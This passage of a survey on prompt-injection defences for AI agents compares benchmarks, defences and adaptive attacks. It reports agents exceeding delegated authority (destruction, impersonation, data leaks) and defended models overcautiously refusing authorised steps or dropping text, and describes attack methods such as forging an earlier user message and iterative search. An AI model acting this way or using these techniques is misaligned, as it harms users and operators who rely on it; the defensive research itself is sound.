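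Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
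- **Attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but both of its utility scores would also be zero. Utility under attack detects failures that the other two scores miss. For example, an agent can refuse to send the attacker money but get so distracted by the planted text that it never pays the user's bill.

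The attack success rate also depends on how competent the agent is, so a low rate can be a sign of a weak agent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works.

When AgentDojo came out in June 2024, the best model completed less than 66% of its tasks when not under attack. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model with only 12 billion parameters completed 84.5%. It also tests the model on AgentDyn (Hao Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of more open-ended, multi-turn tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. The outside text in these tasks can contain instructions that the agent has to follow as well as injected ones, so a defence that makes the agent ignore all instructions in tool outputs should do badly.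 The model completed 61.7% of AgentDyn's tasks.

### The cost of enforced designs

CaMeL is a defence whose interpreter checks where each value came from before a tool call. Its designers report that an agent using CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a difference of about seven tasks.

With an older model the loss looks much larger. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks without a defence and 53.6% with CaMeL. They measured the first figure themselves but took the second from CaMeL's designers because they could not fully reproduce the results, so the 29-point gap compares results from two teams' setups. Some of the gap may be real, since a model that is worse at writing a whole program in advance should lose more tasks under CaMeL.

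In the same comparison, the undefended agent's utility fell to 50.0% under attack, while CaMeL's was 54.5%, about the same as without an attack. If a is the share of tasks that come with an attack, the undefended agent completes (83.0 − 33.0a)% of tasks and CaMeL completes (53.6 + 0.9a)%. The two are equal at a = 0.87, so with GPT-4o, CaMeL completes more tasks only if attackers tamper with more than about 87% of them. This calculation ignores the harm that successful attacks do, so an operator would normally adopt CaMeL at a far lower attack rate.

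CaMeL also needs more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL took 8,417 seconds to complete a set of banking and Slack runs, 2.5 times as long as the researchers' own defence.

These averages depend on the mix of tasks. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES have the most trouble when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. Going by Costa and colleagues' percentages, this is true of about 7 of the 16 banking tasks but only 2 of the 40 office tasks, so these designs would lose more utility on average if AgentDojo had as many banking tasks as office tasks.

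Utility scores also leave out the user's time. Prudentia requires fewer user approvals than FIDES, but both get full credit for any task they complete. ToolFence's extra model calls take time, but they don't affect its utility score.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also leave the agent loop as it is and train the model to resist injections. SecAlign, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. Each training example contains a user's request, data with an injected instruction, and two answers, one to the request and one to the injection. Training makes the model more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. This protection depends on the model recognising the injection, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

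Dhouib and colleagues found that, as a side effect, this kind of training can stop an agent from completing authorised tasks on its own. In one example, the user authorises a password change and tells the agent to complete it without further help. The original model retrieves the verification code with its tools and changes the password, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. They suggest this happens because the training includes many examples of instructions in tool outputs that the model should ignore and few that it should follow.

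Their own method, RAISED, uses the original model as the teacher. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks with working tools, many of which require it to follow legitimate guidance from a tool output. It solves them and, in separate calls, writes injections to insert into the tool outputs. A second copy, the student, then learns to behave as the frozen copy did before the injections were there. At each token i of the frozen copy's solution, qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution over the next token, given the clean text. The student p receives the text hᵢ′, which may or may not contain an injection, and training minimises

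Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The student does best by acting as if the injection were absent. It cannot do this by ignoring the whole tool output, because the frozen copy relied on the legitimate part.

On AgentDojo, with Google's Gemma 4 model, RAISED reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign achieved almost the same attack success rate (1.1%) but reduced utility by seven points. The difference in utility was larger on AgentDyn, where the model completed 60.0% of tasks with RAISED and 45.6% with SecAlign, compared with 61.7% with no defence.

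The loss from SecAlign seems to occur mainly in tasks where Gemma has to act on what a tool returns, rather than in tool use generally. On five other test sets without attacks, the SecAlign-trained model scored within about a point of the original model or higher, and on one of them, WorkBench, it outscored both the original model and RAISED.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's architecture instead. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which sets how much weight every earlier token gets when the model produces the next one. The surrounding software labels each token as trusted or untrusted, and every head gets a small set of learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its weights according to these labels. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an injected instruction. If its gates are 1 for trusted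 text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises from 50% to 1/1.1, or about 91%. Other heads can keep their gates for untrusted text open, so the model can still read it. For Llama-3.3-70B, this method adds 46,080 trainable numbers, whereas SecAlign trains 349 million.

The gates avoid some side effects of SecAlign. When Shilov and colleagues gave the models a worked example before each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the original Llama model answered 93.7% correctly, the gated model 93.2% and the SecAlign model 2.0%. The SecAlign model often answered the worked example instead of the question. It also continued a recipe from an earlier turn after the conversation had moved on to something else. Its training data had only single-turn requests, and Shilov and colleagues don't rule out that more varied data would fix this. But they trained the gates on the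 same data, and the gated model did not have the problem.

The table gives percentage scores before and after each defence. The GPT-4o rows come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the Gemma rows from Dhouib and colleagues, and the Llama rows from Shilov and colleagues. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, the Sanitizer, is a second language model that rewrites each tool output to remove suspected injections before the agent reads it.

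| Defence | Model | Test set | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (its designers' figures) | – | AgentDojo | 84 → 77 | – | – |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 83.0 → 53.6 | 50.0 → 54.5 | 57.7 → 0.0 |
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 83.0 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 69.2 | 57.7 → 0.0 |
| SecAlign | Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo | 84.5 → 77.3 | 64.0 → 74.8 | 39.5 → 1.1 |
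| RAISED | Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo | 84.5 → 83.5 | 64.0 → 80.5 | 39.5 → 1.0 |
| SecAlign | Gemma 4 12B | AgentDyn | 61.7 → 45.6 | 55.5 → 46.2 | 53.4 → 1.0 |
| RAISED | Gemma 4 12B | AgentDyn | 61.7 → 60.0 | 55.5 → 55.5 | 53.4 → 1.6 |
| SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 53.7 → 67.0 | 36.2 → 63.9 | 23.1 → 2.1 |
| Attention gates | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 53.7 → 58.5 | 36.2 → 52.4 | 23.1 → 0.9 |
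| SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDyn | 33.7 → 41.7 | 30.9 → 38.3 | 18.5 → 5.4 |
| Attention gates | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDyn | 33.7 → 18.3 | 30.9 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 1.4 |

Only rows with the same model, test set and testers are safe to compare. GPT-4o without a defence completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original 2024 tests but 83.0% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' runs. That difference is larger than most of the drops in task completion in the table. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also count 949 pairs of tasks and attacker goals, compared with 629 in the original tests. One AgentDojo task is about one percentage point, so Gemma completed just one fewer task with RAISED.

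With SecAlign, Gemma's usefulness score on AgentDyn fell by 16 points, while Llama's rose by 8. Dhouib and colleagues trained the Gemma version themselves and stopped early, because longer training reduced attacks further but did more damage to the model's other abilities. Shilov and colleagues used a published SecAlign version of Llama. The name of a defence is therefore not enough to predict its effect on usefulness. Each team also ran the comparison that favoured its own method. All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance.

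The attention gates show why a second test set matters. On AgentDojo, they don't appear to make agents less useful, and Llama completes slightly more tasks with them. On AgentDyn, where outside text also contains instructions that the agent needs, they reduce the number of tasks Llama completes by almost half. Shilov and colleagues say that strict separation of instructions from data suits only tasks in which outside text is merely data.

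### Boundaries in a prompt and boundaries in software

Many operators put untrusted text between markers and tell the model that everything inside them is data. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared this with software that removes forbidden material before the model receives it, using three kinds of test. In the first, a document contained an injected instruction. In the second, the model could see another customer's secret, along with a request for it. In the third, a tool output contained an instruction to take an action that the user's policy did not allow. Each kind had eight cases, run on two models, so each figure below is out of 16 runs.

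| Defence | Followed the injected instruction | Revealed the secret | Chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Markers and a warning | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Removing other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden tools from the text | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter, both removals and markers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The markers reduced forbidden actions slightly, but the models revealed the secret three times as often. With so few runs, the increase could be partly chance. Removing the other customer's record stopped the leak completely but had no effect on forbidden actions, while removing the tool names did the reverse.

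The experiment is weak evidence about current agents. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and a run counted as a failure only if the output contained an exact marker string, so a paraphrased secret would have passed. The zeros were also nearly guaranteed, since a model is very unlikely to produce a random code it never received. But this also makes the removals easier to trust than the markers, because an auditor can check whether the code is in the model's input without predicting what any model would do with it. Alpay and Alpay add that protecting real actions would also require checking the model's output, which they did not test.

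The removals worked because every record had a label that correctly identified its customer. In a real database, one passage might contain information about two customers, and the software would then either leak some of it or withhold too much.

### When the defence deletes the text

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a test that detects when an agent leaves out text it should have processed. For example, a customer service agent might be translating a product review that contains a sentence telling readers to ignore the other reviews. If the agent leaves that sentence out, an ordinary test records a successful defence because the agent did not obey it, even though the user asked for a translation of the whole review.

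In SecFid, the model can execute an injected sentence, process it as data or ignore it, and each leads to a different output. For example, the task might be to list every university in a document, and the injected sentence might ask which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes the sentence answers "California". A model that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, because the sentence names a university. A model that ignores it lists only the other universities. If the injected sentence contained nothing relevant to the task, the second and third outputs would be the same, as they are in most older tests.

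The SecFid benchmark has 1,168 examples of translating text, editing it, extracting names and counting names. The text in each example includes a sentence that the model could execute as an instruction. Security is the share of examples in which the model does not execute that sentence, and fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored highly on both.

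| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

DefensiveTokens, another published defence, is nearly as secure as SecAlign on the smaller Llama model but drops far more text. It also dropped more in the 574 examples where the undefended model had obeyed the injected sentence. According to the project's page, *SecFid* (2026), the model ignored the sentence in 60% of these examples with DefensiveTokens and 37% with SecAlign. It processed the sentence properly in 27% with DefensiveTokens and 54% with SecAlign.

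An output can count as faithful even if the model did not do the task correctly. For example, a model that translates the injected question and also answers it is scored as faithful but insecure. The high fidelity of the undefended Llama models therefore includes many outputs in which they did what the attacker wanted. The injected sentences were mostly harmless questions, some with typical attack phrases added, so the security scores do not measure how often these models would make a forbidden payment.

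Averaged over seven commercial models, the highest reasoning setting raised security by 12.6 points but did not improve fidelity, which fell by 0.9 points. The trade-off also appeared in 252 scenarios with tools, where security was between 94% and 100% but fidelity was only between 32% and 73%.

In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, training the SecAlign version of the small Llama model to prefer processing a sentence over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it, raised fidelity on editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security stayed above 99%. The training contained no editing tasks. This is one model and one type of task, but it suggests that much of the lost text was a result of what earlier training rewarded rather than a necessary consequence of security. The abstract in ICML's conference listing claims that defences "inevitably impair" a model's handling of harmless text that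 looks like instructions, which is stronger than these results support.

Where a trade-off remains, the right balance depends on the job. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note that accompanies the SecFid paper, points out that a translation service might do better to keep a suspicious sentence that an agent with access to money should drop.

### Detecting attacks and reporting them

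Some defences use a classifier, a small model that examines incoming text and flags likely injections. If the classifier raises no false alarms, filtering does not reduce utility in the absence of an attack, but it can reduce utility substantially during one. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 left Gemma's benign utility unchanged and reduced successful attacks from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

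Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether such classifiers can recognise an attack that contains no obvious command. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They measured the probability that a classifier gives a random email of the first kind a higher score than a random email of the second kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2.

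Meta did not train the classifiers for this task, and probably no classifier that reads only the email could do it well. Recognising a false claim of authorisation requires knowing what the user has allowed, and the email does not contain that information. The result reflects a limit of filters of this kind more than a fault in these two products.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also used these emails for the experiment described earlier, in which SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, replied without permission more often than the original. One explanation they offer is that the training taught the model to resist text that looks like an injection, and these emails don't. That would explain why SecAlign didn't help, but not why it did worse than the original.

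Shilov and colleagues found a similar result when they asked models to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject, a collection of injections that people wrote for a public contest. The SecAlign model called tools in about 30% of runs, although the user had not asked for any action. Attacks on it succeeded in 12.7% of runs, compared with 2.1% for the original Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used emails from the same collection and found that neither model sent anything. The two studies used different prompts, which was apparently enough to make SecAlign less secure than the undefended model in the first study.

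In their LLMail-Inject test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told the models to report suspicious content. The original model flagged 89.8% of the 4,300 injections, and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. The attack success rate was zero for both, but a company that relies on its agent to warn it about attacks would have received far fewer warnings from SecAlign.

The attention gates also reduced the share of injections that the model flagged, from 11.0% to 3.1% on a similar test with gpt-oss-20b. When Shilov and colleagues left on only the gates of the heads that had learned to pay more attention to untrusted text, the model flagged 28.2% and still sent fewer unauthorised emails than the original model. Resisting attacks and reporting them may therefore not conflict, but a developer who measures only attack success would have no reason to look for a setting that achieves both.

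### Why a zero can mislead

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer and CaMeL both have an attack success rate of 0.0%, and the Sanitizer completes 20 percentage points more of the tasks. The attack success rate does not distinguish between the kinds of security they provide. CaMeL's policy holds whatever its models output, while the Sanitizer works only if a language model notices and removes every injection.

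The Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero on three of the four test sets Bhagwatkar and colleagues used. They conclude that the test sets are too easy, not that the problem is solved. Many of the attacks use conspicuous tags or fixed phrases that a second model can spot immediately. When they tried seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless metadata, 12.5% of attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks got past the Sanitizer, and adding an attacker that adapted to the defence raised the total to 30%.

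They also found faults in the scoring, and these can distort results in either direction:

- In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Other tasks fail if the agent sends one message too many, even if it also sent the right one. Correcting such problems raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
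- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose it, and then counts its use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.
- The same test set gives full marks for utility to an agent that simply calls every available tool.
- InjecAgent, an older test set, does not measure utility at all, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

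A defence that stops every attack in a well-built test may still fail in use. Suppose the 949 AgentDojo pairs were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, and none succeeded. A true success rate of p would produce this result with probability (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The result would therefore be compatible with about 3 successes in every 1,000 attacks. At that rate, an agent that reads thousands of hostile messages could expect several attacks to succeed.

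Treating the 949 pairs as a random sample is also much too generous. They combine a limited number of tasks and goals, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a single style of attack for all of them, so they amount to far fewer than 949 independent trials. Real attackers choose whichever attack works. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b with no added defence resisted all of InjecAgent's fixed attacks, but an attacker trained against it succeeded 95% of the time. The shortage of tasks that require a change of plan, which Xiang and colleagues criticise, also makes rigid defences seem to reduce usefulness less than they do.

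A fixed test can show that a defence fails, because one successful attack refutes a claim of complete security. It can also reveal mistakes in the software or policy of a design like CaMeL, but the claim that such a design blocks unknown attacks has to rest on how it works. A trained model or a filter has no support for that claim beyond test results, and if no attack succeeds, the results show only that the defence stopped the attacks in the test.

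Fixed tests measure lost usefulness better than security, because ordinary users, unlike attackers, don't change their requests to make a defence fail. They can still miss losses that their tasks don't reveal, as AgentDojo did with the attention gates and older tests did with deleted text. The measurements so far fit the weak form of the claim but don't prove it. The enforced designs lost tasks, while RAISED lost almost none but offers no guarantee. A better enforced design might lose fewer tasks than the current ones.

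## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's attacks predate most of the defences in the previous section, so they cannot exploit how a particular defence works. A real attacker can read the paper describing the defence, set up a copy of the agent and try again after each failure.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) separates two abilities that researchers often both call "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker sees how the agent responded to one attempt and revises the next. A convincing test gives the attacker both abilities. Designs get published or leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails for all its users at once. Retrying also takes little effort when each attempt is an email.

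### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, ten aimed at prompt injection and two mainly at jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks text to show which parts to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Three others, including SecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that look for injections. The last two rely on a hidden check. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as caused by an injection.

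Every attack followed the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. Depending on the defence, the team used gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search run by language models, or people. In the search on AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the agent's earlier responses and wrote new candidates, while a second model scored progress from 1 to 10. The search could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios.

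The table compares this search with one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Search | Benign utility | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74.2% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75.3% | 14 |
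| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73.2% | 14 |
| Protect AI filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39.2% | 30 |
| PIGuard filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39.2% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72.2% | 21 |
| Model Armor filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 58.8% | 22 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 57.7% | 20 |
| SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73.2% | 37 |
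| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72.2% | 58 |

SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search found attacks that succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. PIGuard was the most resistant of the defences shown with Gemini, but it lowered the agent's utility by 35 points and still failed in most scenarios.

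Four defences needed other test sets. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which rely on training, failed in every case, and RPO, an optimised safety prompt, failed in 98% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, the attacker made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Attackers can succeed more often when they know how the defence works. Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of the defence and in 95% with one.

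These percentages count a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked, which is a much harsher measure than the share of attempts that succeed. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Only 0.4% of the submissions against MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on the one task tested, but the attackers collectively beat every challenge in the contest. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the people collectively broke all 29 and the search broke 69%.

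Nasr and colleagues left out plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL. Such agents plan before they read the attacker's text, so the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. All twelve defences they tested depend on a model resisting or noticing an injection, with nothing outside the model to enforce the protection. The results therefore provide strong evidence against that kind of defence but very little evidence about limits outside the model. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing plan-then-execute designs on tasks where the plan partly depends on untrusted data. These designs also lose the most utility on those tasks.

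### Public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which anyone can attack simulated agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Scenarios |
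|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 22 | 44 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 | 41 |

In the first contest, entrants could either talk to the agent directly or plant text in something it would read. Only the second method is prompt injection, and it succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for the first. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. One attack was enough to compromise the agent in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

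The second contest covered only prompt injection and had a stricter test for success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so entrants didn't seem to be running out of attacks.

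Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were also the most successful against the other models, working between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems right for attackers of similar skill and effort, but better attackers might achieve higher rates.

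Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. The results should reveal more about deployed systems than simulations do.

### An attacker who forges the context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an attacker that tried to manipulate an agent's beliefs about what its user had authorised. The agent was their email assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its user had asked only for something like a summary. The attacker, another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the assistant's system prompt and had to write an email that would make the assistant send a message.

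The experiment ran three separate streams of attacks in each of 150 sampled scenarios. Each stream tried up to 15 versions of the email and stopped as soon as one worked. After each version, a judge model recorded which false claims the assistant had accepted. The attacker succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7%), compared with 1 (0.67%) for the original emails.

Retrying explains only part of the difference, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The comparison also reflects a different and better kind of attack. The original emails claimed authorisation in the sender's own voice, and the assistant recognised this as an injection in the example given. The attacker's most common successful strategy was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's own instruction.

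The best emails also worked unchanged on models the attacker had never tried. They succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

In a second version, the attacker could argue only from the user's interests, for example by describing the harm of not replying, and could not invent quotes or prior agreements. This attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so the rate for persuasion alone is probably lower. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this part as exploratory.

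Agents make related mistakes when nobody is attacking. In the delegation experiment described earlier, a history of ordinary requests made agents less likely to exceed what the user had delegated. They still carried out 93% to 94% of the legitimate requests, so the history had not simply made them passive. Of the 300 requests they should have refused, 129 involved destruction, impersonation or leaked data.

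In the earlier experiment with two requests in one email, some agents acted as though permission for the first also covered the second, even though the emails contained no forged authority or special pressure. An attacker could exploit this just by getting a colleague to pass on a request along with routine work. A test that uses only obvious injected commands would not detect this weakness.

### When more training attacks give weaker protection

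Developers also use automated attackers to improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI trained it partly because its latest models already scored close to the maximum on the common robustness tests. An attacker that finds more successful attacks might also provide better training material.

He and his colleagues found a case where it did not. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives the counts behind the percentages.

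| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the strongest of three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The sample is only 40 tasks. If the two results came from independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the difference of 20 percentage points would run from about −1 to 41, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation given that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the original model on them, so the test covers known weak spots.

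He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, reusing it earns more reward than looking for another. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model is therefore retrained on thousands of versions of a few tricks. They don't claim this is the only cause, and they have not compared their automated measure of variety with human judgement.

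The PIPETTE system rewards the attacker for successful attacks that use a new technique. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

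No defence did this well against the search by Nasr and colleagues, but PIPETTE faced weaker attackers. They ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, while the earlier search used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries. The PIPETTE researchers accept that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often.

### System cards and the arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The earlier figure of 63% for a hundred attempts at 1% each comes from this formula. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include enough detail to check the formula.

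Anthropic published all the results below, including those for its competitor's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from the Opus 5 card. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, gives the Opus 5 figures and the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8. The last column is calculated from the formula.

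| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
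| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's success rate in every row, but always by less than they would if attempts were independent, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 95 out of 100 scenarios resist every attack, and each attempt on the other 5 succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but a hundred attempts at each scenario would break only those 5, rather than the roughly 63 expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

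The second Gray Swan contest fits this explanation. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues used against Data Sentinel failed at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. The success rate of such an attacker's first attempt is a poor predictor of its success rate on the fiftieth.

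The newer benchmark may leave out most of this learning. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, and it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns. If the 15 attempts come from that fixed collection, the attacker retries but doesn't adapt. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeed 0.5% of the time on the benchmark, but VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built with Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with added safeguards. Adaptation may explain only part of the gap, because the scenarios differ.

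Attack success also depends on the environment. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, despite its result with a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes 5% of the time.

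Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's rates because the companies used different tests.

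Gray Swan has since published its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia and runs contests that AI developers sponsor.

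### Why limits on retries matter

Successful searches against SecAlign took a median of 37 queries, so software that cut the attacker off after 10 would have prevented at least half of them without making the model any more resistant. Hiding the results from the attacker also helps. The search had access to the agent's responses and, when attacking a filter, to the filter's confidence score, but someone who emails a stranger's assistant may see nothing unless the attack works.

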